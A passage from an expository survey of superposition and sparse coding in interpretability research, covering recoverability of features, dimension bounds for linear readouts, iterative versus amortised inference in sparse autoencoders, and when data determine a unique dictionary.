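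For two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues compared the loss of three solutions: keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, and storing both in opposite directions. As sparsity or relative importance varies, the best solution switches suddenly, like a phase change in physics. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) shows that, in larger networks, storing features without any superposition is never optimal if they are independent, equally important and rarely active.

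Networks represent features differently when they occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features that were always active at the same time. The networks gave the two features in a pair orthogonal directions if there was room. Otherwise they placed the two side by side, or merged them into one direction when features were active more often. In the example of French legal text, if "French" and "law" always occurred together in the training data and the network had room for only one direction, it might well store just the combination. A dictionary with a single atom for French legal text would then describe the network correctly.

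Elhage and colleagues argue that in these networks, sparse structure in superposition is the "ground truth" and not just a useful interpretation. That is right, but only because the experimenters supplied z. They also say it's very unclear how much carries over to real networks, and they suspect the neat geometric shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model.

### Overlap and recoverability

Polysemantic neurons were the original reason to suspect superposition, but they are weak evidence for it because they can occur without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored on two neurons, one each. Rotating the two feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so the features don't interfere.

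Prieto and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions and by what a decoder can recover from them. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. Every feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set.
2. Some decoder recovers every feature in the set with R² of at least 1 − ε, for a chosen tolerance ε.

R² for feature i is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error in zᵢ to the variance of zᵢ. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always outputs the mean of zᵢ.

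Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and their directions are d₁ = 1 and d₂ = −1, so x = z₁ − z₂. A ReLU decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(x) and the second as ReLU(−x). It is wrong only when both are active, because then x = 0 and it reports neither. That happens with probability p², and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

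R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 this is 0.89, and for p = 0.01 it is 0.99.

The best linear decoder does much worse. Its R² is the squared correlation between z₁ and x. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of x is 2p(1 − p), so R² is ½ for every p, and sparsity doesn't help. A researcher who tested this network with a linear probe (a linear readout trained to detect one property) might conclude that the network represents each feature poorly, even though a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

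Correlations between features can also satisfy the second condition, as sparsity does. Prieto and colleagues trained networks like the toy models to compress lists of which words, out of 10,000, appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Words in real text are correlated, and the networks used these correlations. The direction for "December" overlaps with the one for "Christmas", so the presence of one word helps to reconstruct the other, and the interference is useful instead of harmful. Words with related meanings formed clusters when the hidden layer was narrow, with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training also penalised large weights. If the correlations are strong enough, even a linear decoder can recover the features, and Prieto and colleagues regard principal component analysis as a form of superposition in this sense. A network can therefore have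 features in superposition that aren't sparse, and there is then no particular reason to expect sparse coding to find them.

### How many dimensions a readout needs

Compressed sensing is the study of when a few measurements are enough to recover a sparse vector. Here the measurements are the n entries of x and the sparse vector is z. If the directions are suitably random and at most k of the m features are active, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover z exactly, provided the decoder solves an optimisation problem to find the code with the smallest L1 norm among all codes that rebuild x.

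A network's next layer doesn't solve such a problem. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that x = Dz. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·x is close to zᵢ. They proved that for linear accessibility to hold for every combination of k active features out of m, about k²·log m dimensions are enough, and at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary.

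The k² comes from interference adding up across active features. If every pair of directions overlaps by at most μ, then k active features can disturb a reading by up to kμ, so keeping the error below ε requires μ to be at most ε/k. Random directions in n dimensions have a largest overlap of roughly √(log m / n), so n has to be about k²·log m / ε². The lower bound is harder to prove because the proof has to rule out every choice of directions and probes.

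Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and an activation function to the probe doesn't help much. This is consistent with the ReLU's success in one dimension, because the ReLU only doubled the number of features there, and bounds of this kind ignore constant factors. The ReLU also failed whenever both features were active, so it wouldn't meet a guarantee covering every combination if k were 2.

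Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put numbers into the formulas in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. With a million features and 100 active at once, a sparse solver needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the solver but far too few for the linear readout. Both figures come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so they indicate how differently the requirements grow but don't measure what a real model needs.

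The larger figure also covers the worst possible combination of features. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) instead calculates how many dimensions make a linear readout very likely to work for a given combination, if the directions are random. This number grows as k·log m, without the square. For a million features with 100 active, an error of at most ½, a 1% chance of failure and no noise, Vompa's formula, which includes the constants, gives about 15,300 dimensions, still more than 4,096.

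A readout can be reliable enough for a neuron that needs one particular feature but not for a researcher who wants the full list of features present. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), the interference in a single reading is typically about √(k/n), which is 0.16 for k = 100 and n = 4,096. The reading is therefore usually well above ½ for a feature with value 1 and well below ½ for an absent feature. But if the interference is roughly Gaussian, about 0.07% of absent features will still exceed ½. Out of a million, that is around 700 false positives, compared with 100 features that are present.

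These results also affect which vector should be called the "feature", the direction dᵢ or the probe that reads the feature out. Garg and colleagues show that the two need not be similar, because the probe only has to be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features. In an extreme construction, all the dᵢ point almost the same way and each is almost orthogonal to its own probe, yet every feature can still be read. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, the probe and the direction must nearly coincide. In neuroscience, the probe corresponds to a receptive field and the direction to an atom.

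For a fixed k, the formulas allow the number of features m to grow exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues note that if each feature instead has a fixed probability p of being active, then k = pm grows with m, and m can only grow in proportion to n. The smaller p is, the more features fit per dimension. In the example above, p is one in 10,000, so doubling the 920 dimensions would make room for two million features.

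### The reversal of roles

In the model of V1, neurons carry a sparse code for the image, which is the dense signal. Under superposition, the network's neurons are the dense signal, and no part of the network has to hold the sparse code.

| | Dense signal x | Sparse code z | Where z comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding model of V1 | The image | The activity of neurons | The neurons compute it from the image |
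| Toy model | The hidden layer | The input features | The experimenters supply it |
| Language model | The activation | Values of hypothetical features | A researcher infers it from the activation |

The reversal could be only a difference in where the features are. Elhage and colleagues describe finding the feature directions of a trained network as a fairly standard sparse coding problem, and the mathematics is the same whichever of the two vectors belongs to neurons. They also mention a hypothesis in neuroscience that both arrangements occur in one brain. On this hypothesis, a brain area computes with a sparse code, then compresses it to send it to another area along a limited number of nerve fibres. If so, a feature that had its own cell in the first area would be a direction across many fibres on the way to the second, and it would be odd to say that it had become a different kind of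 object.

The two systems also have more important differences than location. A coefficient in the V1 model predicts a cell's activity, which researchers can check with an electrode. A coefficient inferred from an activation has no corresponding cell to record, so researchers have to test it indirectly. The two systems may also be sparse for different reasons. Firing uses energy, so the brain saves energy by keeping few cells active. In the toy models, nothing rewards a sparse hidden layer. The features are sparse because the things they represent are rare in the world, just as most texts are not about any given subject.

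Features in sparse coding and features in superposition also differ in whether their values must be recoverable. Lewicki and Sejnowski found the true atoms for four mixed sources even though the sources' values were partly guesses. Under Prieto and colleagues' definition, those sources would not be represented in superposition at a strict tolerance, because no decoder could recover their values. The stricter requirement makes sense for a feature that the rest of the network is supposed to use, because a direction would be useless to the network if nothing could read its value.

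Whether a feature in superposition is the same kind of object as a feature in sparse coding therefore depends on which classical notion of a feature is meant. A feature in superposition is closest to an ingredient of the data, rather than the contribution of a cell. The claim that the data is a sum of ingredients is more literal for activations than for photographs, because a network computes its activations by adding vectors, and researchers can inspect every weight involved. It is still uncertain whether the network adds only a few feature directions at a time, each scaled by the value of its feature.

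### Whether real activations are sparse sums

The premise is that the representations of separate things add and that only a few terms are needed. Klindt and colleagues tested the first part on a vision transformer, a network for images with an architecture like that of a language model. They added the representations of a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, then compared the sum with the representation of a picture of both. They did the same with photographs of a dog and a cat. Over ten such examples, the sum matched the combined representation significantly better than a baseline did (p < 0.00001). Adding the pixels of the images gave no such match (p ≈ 0.88). So the additive model may suit a network's activations better than it suits the images for which Olshausen and Field developed it. However, ten examples from a vision model are limited evidence about language, and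 representations could add without being sparse.

An early test of the second part was Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They first needed a way to measure sparsity, because simply counting the nonzero coefficients overestimated the number of features in artificial data. They preferred a normalised loss,

(‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁) / (λ · the largest coefficient),

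with each quantity averaged over the data. If the reconstruction is perfect and three features are active with equal strength, this equals 3. On artificial sparse data the measure tracked the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. It also separated sparse data from three kinds of data that were not sparse sums.

Deng and colleagues then applied it to the token embeddings of small BERT, GPT-2-type and TinyStories models. These embeddings, the vectors with which a model first encodes each token, were all much sparser than random Gaussian vectors. They also found that every layer was sparse in four BERT models, and that the first and last layers were the sparsest.

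This supports the premise only weakly. Real activations could easily differ from Gaussian noise without being sparse sums of features, for example if they formed clusters. The estimated number of active features is also meaningful only if the premise is true. And the measure may get worse when there are many more features than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis says there are, because sparse sums then start to look Gaussian.

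Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and accounted for most of the variance in its activations with few active latents, so a sparse sum is evidently a fair approximation there. The remainder could consist of rarer features that the dictionary lacks, or of something that isn't a sparse sum at all, and we can't tell which from the share of variance explained. Good scores on other tests don't settle the question either. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

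Barin-Pacela and colleagues asked whether a sparse code makes the information in activations easier to use. They trained classifiers to detect properties of text from either raw activations or sparse codes. On Pythia-70M, sparse coding with a separate optimisation for each activation was the only unsupervised method that beat the raw activations. We would expect this if the code undid some of the superposition, but a nonlinear transformation can also help a simple classifier for other reasons. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the same method beat TopK autoencoders on all eight datasets, but that result is better evidence about how the methods compare than about whether activations contain superposition.

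Even where a sparse description works, there may be no clear line between a few active features and the rest. Vompa finds that coefficients fall off steeply from largest to smallest in language models, more so than in vision models. The recordings from macaque V1 had a similar tail of weaker but still informative responses. The theorems about k active features assume that every other coefficient is zero or small enough to treat as noise. With a long tail of small coefficients, k depends partly on where a researcher sets the cutoff.

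## How each method decides which features are present

Inference is the step of choosing a data point's code, which determines which of the dictionary's atoms describe it. Classical sparse coding solves for the code separately at each data point, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses amortised inference, in which one trained function predicts the codes for all inputs. The two methods can identify different features as present, even with the same atoms and the same x.

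### An iterative solver

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, minimises the usual objective, ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, for a fixed dictionary. It starts from z = 0 and repeats two operations:

v = z + (1/L)·Dᵀ(x − Dz)

zᵢ = sign(vᵢ)·max(|vᵢ| − λ/(2L), 0)

The first operation raises the coefficients of atoms that match the part of the input the current code doesn't reconstruct. The second moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/(2L), stopping at zero if the coefficient would otherwise change sign. To keep the steps from overshooting, L has to be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which is 2 for the three-atom dictionary.

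Take x = (1, 1), L = 2 and λ = 0.2, so the shrinkage per step is 0.05. The matches Dᵀx are (1, 1, 1.41), and halving them and subtracting 0.05 gives the first code, (0.45, 0.45, 0.657). All three atoms are active at this point. The code then changes as follows:

| Step | z₁ and z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.657 |
| 20 | 0.311 | 0.854 |
| 40 | 0.164 | 1.061 |
| 60 | 0.018 | 1.268 |
| 63 | 0 | 1.299 |
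| Limit | 0 | 1.314 |

From step 1 to step 62, the reconstruction stays at (0.915, 0.915), and only how much each atom contributes to it changes. In each step, the remaining error raises z₁ and z₂ by 0.043 and z₃ by 0.060, because d₃ matches the error better. Shrinkage then lowers all three by 0.05. So z₃ grows slightly at each step while z₁ and z₂ shrink, until only d₃ is left.

Collecting the terms that involve z shows why d₁ ends up silent:

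v = (1/L)·Dᵀx + (I − DᵀD/L)·z.

The second matrix has a negative entry for every pair of atoms with a positive overlap, and these entries produce explaining away. At the end of the run, x contributes 0.5 to v₁, and the overlap with d₃ subtracts 0.465. The remaining 0.035 is less than the 0.05 of shrinkage, so z₁ is zero. The atom d₁ still matches x quite well, but d₃ already accounts for the part of x that d₁ would have explained.

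A faster version called FISTA adds momentum, so each step also continues some of the previous change. It may still need several dozen steps to produce an accurate code, as Gregor and LeCun (2010) note in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*.

### What a single pass leaves out

The first step of ISTA is nearly a sparse autoencoder's encoder. When z = 0, no feature is active yet to explain away the others, so the step only multiplies x by a matrix and applies a threshold. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the common encoders from this single step by making the matrix and offsets trainable. The sparsity penalty determines the nonlinearity. An L1 penalty on nonnegative codes gives a ReLU with a threshold, and a limit of k nonzero coefficients gives TopK. A penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients gives JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves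 larger ones unchanged.

For x = (2, 1), the methods give these codes if the encoder's rows equal the atoms and the offsets are zero:

| Method | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L1 norm with exact reconstruction | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | (2, 1) |
| TopK with k = 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.12 | (3.5, 1.5) |
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | (3.5, 2.5) |

TopK selects the right atoms here because it keeps only the two most active units. But it counts the overlap between the atoms twice, because it computes each coefficient without adjusting for the other. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) justifies the TopK encoder as an approximation to a sparse-recovery algorithm for atoms that overlap little, but these atoms overlap a lot.

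Training can improve on this by choosing rows that differ from the atoms. For a point with nonnegative entries, the exact code with the smallest L1 norm is

z₁ = x₁ − s, z₂ = x₂ − s, z₃ = √2·s, where s = min(x₁, x₂).

If x₁ and x₂ are positive and unequal, a code with only d₁ and d₂ uses just as few atoms, so this code is the sparsest only by the L1 measure. A ReLU unit with row (1, −1) computes z₁ exactly, since ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = x₁ − s, and one with row (−1, 1) computes z₂ in the same way.

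No ReLU unit can compute z₃. The correct value is 0 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the unit's input before the ReLU must be zero or negative at both points. That input is a linear function of x plus a constant, so it must also be zero or negative halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5). The unit therefore outputs 0 there, but the correct value is 0.71.

This limitation may not show up in an encoder if the data are narrow enough. The unit ReLU(√2(x₁ + x₂ − 1)) gives the correct z₃ at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so an encoder trained on those three points could be perfect on them. At (2, 0) the same unit gives 1.41 instead of 0. With the earlier labels, it would detect French legal text in a text that is very French but not legal. A solver does not depend on training data in this way once the dictionary is fixed.

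### Learned solvers

One-pass encoders, a form of amortised inference, were part of sparse coding long before anyone applied them to language. In *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008) were concerned that solving for each code took too much computation for recognising objects in images, so they trained a single layer to predict the codes.

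Gregor and LeCun pointed out that such a layer activates two edge detectors with similar orientations even when one is enough to represent the edge. Their remedy, LISTA ("learned ISTA"), keeps the form of the iterative algorithm but runs only a few steps. It learns the matrices and thresholds by training to match optimal codes from a conventional solver, so later steps can still perform approximate explaining away.

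They tested it on image patches of 10 by 10 pixels, measuring the squared difference between the predicted and optimal codes:

| Method | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One layer with a threshold | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 3 steps | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| LISTA, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| FISTA, 1 step | 21 | 22 |

A single step of competition roughly halves the error of the one-layer encoder. With 100 atoms, FISTA needed 18 steps to match one step of LISTA, and with 400 atoms it needed 35. Gregor and LeCun explain that LISTA only has to work for inputs like those in its training data, whereas FISTA works for any input. After 10 steps, codes from a related learned solver gave a 1.42% error rate in classifying handwritten digits, compared with 1.33% for fully optimised codes. A code can therefore be slightly wrong and still contain most of the useful information.

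### Signs and sequence

Most sparse autoencoders also differ from classical sparse coding in allowing only nonnegative coefficients. Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits a concept with two opposite ends into two features. Classical sparse coding can represent a direction that separates "male" from "female" with one atom and a signed coefficient, but a standard autoencoder needs two opposite atoms.

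An alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k coefficients of largest magnitude, whether positive or negative. In pairs of sentences that differed only in using "man" or "woman", one latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Across four language models, AbsTopK mostly reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU at the same sparsity. It was also slightly better at changing a model's behaviour. On HarmBench, a safety test, editing one layer of Qwen3-4B raised the score from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK.

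Signed coefficients aren't always more faithful, though. In the smallest toy model of superposition, a network stores two independent features in opposite directions, so that x = z₁ − z₂. A nonnegative code with two atoms can represent those features separately, whereas a signed code merges them into one. Whether opposite directions are one feature or two therefore depends on what the network represents. AbsTopK also still lacks explaining away, because it computes all its coefficients in one pass.

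Matching-pursuit autoencoders bring back some of the iteration. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) turn classical matching pursuit into an encoder with a fixed number of steps. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts this with TopK, which chooses all its active units at once, whereas matching pursuit chooses each unit after removing what the earlier ones explain. Choosing units in sequence suits features arranged from coarse to fine, because early steps can select a broad feature and later steps can select the details.

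However, the encoder never revises a coefficient. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that if x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ and the two atoms have overlap ρ, picking d₁ first gives it the coefficient a₁ + ρa₂, which includes part of d₂'s contribution. For x = (2, 1), stopping after two steps gives 2.12·d₃ + 0.5·d₁ = (2, 1.5), which is much closer to x than TopK's reconstruction but still wrong.

### The amortisation gap

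The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using one trained function instead of a solver. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a one-layer encoder must have this gap when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. This holds even when x contains enough information for a solver to recover the code exactly.

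Their argument assumes nonnegative codes and an encoder without offsets. Before the ReLU, the units compute WDz. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then unit 1 must have value 1 and every other unit must have value zero or less. The same holds for feature 2. If both are active, their contributions add, so unit 1 has value 1 plus whatever feature 2 contributes. That total must still be 1, so feature 2 contributes zero. Repeating this for every pair shows that WD must be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. That is impossible because Dz has only n dimensions, so WD has rank at most n, which is less than m.

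The theorem is about recovering every sparse code exactly, so it doesn't rule out an encoder that is accurate for most inputs from a particular distribution. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work that guarantees such accuracy under suitable assumptions. The theorem also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers.

To measure the gap, they created data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each true feature with a learned one and averages the correlations between their values. Sparse coding with an iterative solver scored higher than the autoencoder, by over 10% for codes and about 10% for atoms. In a separate test that supplied the true dictionary, a solver starting from the autoencoder's codes did best, followed by an encoder with a hidden layer. The hidden layer also helped with 1,000 features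 in 200 dimensions, when the encoders were trained directly on the true codes.

The solver did less well on a real language model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small and sampled 500 latents from each. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent, and a second instance used it to predict which passages would activate the latent. The median score was about 0.6 for both the standard autoencoder and sparse coding, but 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. They say their solver was probably poorly tuned, and they can't explain why the hidden layer helped so much. The experiment is some evidence against the worry that a stronger encoder must make features less interpretable, but it doesn't show that more accurate inference improves interpretability.

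### Wrong codes or wrong atoms

A sparse autoencoder can fail because its encoder picks the wrong atoms or because the atoms are wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two causes. They generated sparse codes with known features, multiplied them by a random dictionary, and gave the methods only the resulting vectors. Active features had values between 0 and 1.

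Another test used new combinations of familiar features. During training, feature 1 was active only with features from the first half of the list, but in the test it appeared with features from the second half. A classifier then had to predict from the codes whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. An encoder that relied on the features that usually appeared with feature 1 would do well in training and badly in the test.

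FISTA with the true dictionary solved the problem at every size, from 50 to 10,000 features. The classifier was about 97% accurate on new combinations. The paper reports a correlation with the true codes of at least 0.83 on new combinations and at least 0.95 on what appear to be familiar ones. So x contained enough information to recover the features, and the other methods' failures weren't inherent to superposition.

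The crucial test was to keep a trained autoencoder's atoms and replace its encoder with FISTA. This barely helped, with correlations staying between about 0.15 and 0.4. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between FISTA and updating the atoms, reached 0.75 to 0.95 when there weren't too many features. Starting FISTA from the autoencoder's code made no difference after 100 steps, as expected for a convex problem. The learned atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is a bigger problem than the encoder.

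Their more detailed results complicate this in three ways:

- **TopK was an exception at small scale.** With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. FISTA on those atoms reached a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations, while TopK's own codes levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 in a related experiment. In this case the encoder seems to have been the larger fault. One figure caption says TopK's atoms stayed above 0.9 at every size, but the text says the advantage disappeared at larger sizes.
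- **Replacing the encoder did help somewhat elsewhere.** With 5,000 features and a better choice of λ, FISTA raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some autoencoders. An appendix describes such gains as consistent, while the main text says there was no meaningful improvement.
- **Classical dictionary learning also failed at scale.** With 5,000 features, neither it nor the autoencoders found the right directions, and by 10,000 features its correlation had fallen to about 0.3.

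The test also can't fully separate the two faults, because an autoencoder learns its atoms through its encoder. As in the 1996 algorithm, each atom moves towards the reconstruction error on the inputs that activate it. If the encoder activates an atom on the wrong inputs, the atom moves in the wrong direction, and replacing the encoder after training can't undo that. Poor inference during training might therefore have caused the poor atoms. In line with this, classical dictionary learning repaired the autoencoders' atoms when it started from them, at least with 100 features.

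More data helped only the classical method. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, its correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000, while the autoencoders stayed below 0.5 even with 100,000. In a small example with three features, adding a hidden layer to the encoder made the codes almost perfect for familiar combinations, but the encoder treated new combinations as if they were familiar. So the gain that O'Neill and colleagues found from a hidden layer may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

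For real activations no one knows the true codes, so the comparison rests on the text-classification tests mentioned earlier. The average accuracies over the eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Input to the classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Codes from classical dictionary learning | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |
| Codes from the TopK autoencoder | 94.63% |

The results for the individual datasets agree with these averages. Classical dictionary learning led TopK by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and it beat the raw activations on six datasets. On one dataset of news articles, TopK scored 94.62% and the raw activations 94.55%, although the paper states that autoencoder codes never do better than raw activations. On Pythia-70M, the averages were 92.38% for classical dictionary learning and 92.21% for both TopK and the raw activations.

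The advantage over raw activations is only 0.17 points on each model, and no combinations of concepts are held out of the datasets, so they can't be used to test for the failure found on the artificial data. The dictionaries for Pythia-70M were trained on only 50,000 tokens, which is very few for a sparse autoencoder.

### What a language model can read

The most accurate solver isn't necessarily the best choice for finding the features a language model uses. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several classical methods before choosing a sparse autoencoder. They chose it partly because it could scale to the 8 billion data points they wanted to train on, and partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access. Exact sparse recovery is computationally intractable in general,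 so the model is certainly not doing it. A sparse autoencoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers (a matrix multiplication, a nonlinearity and another matrix multiplication), so they expected it to be similarly good at reading features.

The argument has some force, because a solver could find the feature "French" in an activation even if no later layer could extract it. The feature would then describe the activation correctly but play no part in what the model does next. This worry doesn't arise for V1, because the hypothesis there is that the neurons themselves carry out the inference.

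But intractability is a weak reason to think a model can't do better than one pass. It applies to L0 but not to L1, and each step of ISTA consists of matrix multiplications and a threshold, which a network can perform. LISTA came much closer to the optimal code with a few steps, and a language model has many layers. Gregor and LeCun also found that removing about 80% of the connections between LISTA's units raised the error only from about 1.6 to 2.0, so the competition doesn't have to involve every pair of features.

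Width is a more serious obstacle. Full explaining away needs a value for every feature at every step. The one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied had 512 MLP neurons, while their dictionaries had up to 131,072 latents. A larger model might resolve competition among the few features that a particular computation needs, but it is hard to see how it could run a solver over the whole dictionary.

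The comparison between an autoencoder and an MLP layer also has a gap. A latent is a single hidden unit, whereas the output of an MLP layer combines many hidden units. For nonnegative x,

√2·min(x₁, x₂) = √2·[ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)],

so one MLP layer can compute the coefficient of d₃ with two hidden units, although no single latent can. The encoder is therefore weaker than the layer it resembles. O'Neill and colleagues likewise call the restriction to simple encoders overly restrictive, because many rounds of attention and MLP computation produce the activations in the first place.

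Even an encoder exactly as powerful as the model wouldn't necessarily find the features the model uses, because later layers don't influence the encoder's training. It could pick out a direction that the model doesn't use, or miss one that the model reads with a different set of weights. In the artificial data with 5,000 features, fewer than 1% of the latents that a ReLU autoencoder activated matched features that were present. The other activations were errors, and they don't bring the code closer to what a later layer would use. So the argument gives a reason to distrust features that only a powerful solver can find, but little reason to trust those that a weak encoder finds.

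### Whether a different estimator means a different object

If an activation really is a sparse sum of model features, then a solver and an encoder estimate the same code, even when their results differ. The amortisation gap is then an error in one of the estimates. The experiments with artificial data all use activations that are sparse sums of this kind.

The comparison fails if no true code exists independently of the method. Even then, the solver's code is clearly defined as the minimum of a stated objective for this x and this dictionary. An encoder's output depends on its training data, and matching pursuit's code depends on the order in which it picks atoms. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different atoms on some inputs.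 Two researchers could then agree on every atom and on the quality of the reconstruction but disagree about which features are present in a given text.

The atoms of an autoencoder and those of a classical dictionary can be the same kind of object, and even the same directions, while their coefficients mean different things. In the example of French legal text, the solver's coefficient for "French" is zero because that atom isn't needed to reconstruct x once the other atoms are included. A ReLU encoder whose rows equal the atoms gives "French" a positive coefficient, because it measures how well x matches that atom on its own, and x matches it quite well. The encoder's coefficient is therefore more useful for telling whether the text is in French, even though the solver gives the better code.

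## Whether the data fix one dictionary

If atoms are things that researchers discover, two people who analyse the same data should find the same ones. Reordering the atoms, or flipping the sign of an atom and its coefficient together, leaves the fit unchanged, so these differences don't matter. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine it except for such differences.

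Klindt and colleagues argue that a trained network represents the variables behind its data linearly, and that sparse coding can then recover those variables up to their order. For the second step they rely on compressed sensing, which guarantees a unique code when the dictionary is known, but someone studying a language model doesn't know the dictionary or the code.

### A unique code for a known dictionary

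Suppose two different codes z and z′, each with at most k nonzero coefficients, give the same x. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero coefficients, so some set of 2k or fewer atoms is linearly dependent. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. Every code with at most k nonzero coefficients is therefore unique exactly when the spark is greater than 2k.

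The three-atom dictionary has a spark of 3, because any two of its atoms are independent but all three lie in one plane. Its codes are unique when they use one atom but not when they use two. For example, the point (2, 1) equals 2d₁ + d₂, d₁ + √2·d₃ and 2√2·d₃ − d₂.

Having more atoms than dimensions isn't a problem in itself. If the atoms are random directions, the spark is almost certainly n + 1, so codes with up to n/2 atoms are unique however large the dictionary is. But the spark only concerns exact equality. Two very different codes could still give almost the same x, and a small reconstruction error would be enough to confuse them. The restricted isometry property (RIP) excludes this by requiring

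(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1 and every z with at most 2k nonzero coefficients. If two k-atom codes both rebuild x to within ε, then D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). For one-atom codes in the three-atom dictionary, δ is 0.71 because d₃ overlaps with its neighbours, and the codes can differ by up to 3.7ε.

The RIP is hard to check because, with 4,096 atoms and k = 40, it would mean testing about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms. A quicker test uses the coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two atoms. Codes with k active atoms are unique if μ is less than 1/(2k − 1). This test is too strict to help much. In 768 dimensions, 4,096 atoms always have a coherence of at least 0.033, so the test can guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active atoms.

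### A unique dictionary

An unknown dictionary can be identified only if the data combine its atoms in varied ways. Suppose each data point uses k = 2 atoms. Points that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane through the origin, and points that use atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes cross in a line along atom 1. With larger k, the planes become k-dimensional subspaces, but the atoms still lie where the subspaces of different combinations meet.

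The data do not fix one dictionary when some atoms always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such atoms without further assumptions. If every French text in the data were legal and every legal text were French, we might be able to find the plane that contains the directions for both properties, but not tell which direction in it stands for French and which for legal.

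Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that if the true dictionary meets the spark condition, and there are k + 1 random points for each possible combination of k atoms, the points almost certainly determine both the dictionary and the codes. Any method that reconstructs those points perfectly with k atoms each must then have found the original atoms. The theorem requires 2,240 points for 16 atoms with 3 active, and about 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 atoms with 40 active.

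These numbers are sufficient, but the real requirement could be far lower. Spielman, Wang and Wright prove in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) that, for a dictionary of n atoms in n dimensions, on the order of n log n random sparse points determine the coefficients. They also give an algorithm that probably finds the dictionary in practical time if the codes are sparse enough. Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass had reached a similar count in 2010 for a weaker guarantee, that the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 objective. Neither result applies to the overcomplete dictionaries that people use for language models.

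Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment in which the codes stayed the same while the atoms changed. A random matrix compressed 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images to half their dimensions. The atoms that sparse coding learned from the compressed patches look like noise, but correlating their coefficients with the original patches recovers the familiar edge patterns. So the conditions for uniqueness seem to hold at least roughly for natural images, and a feature's coefficients can be more stable than its atom when the data are mapped into a different space.

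### Nearly unique autoencoders

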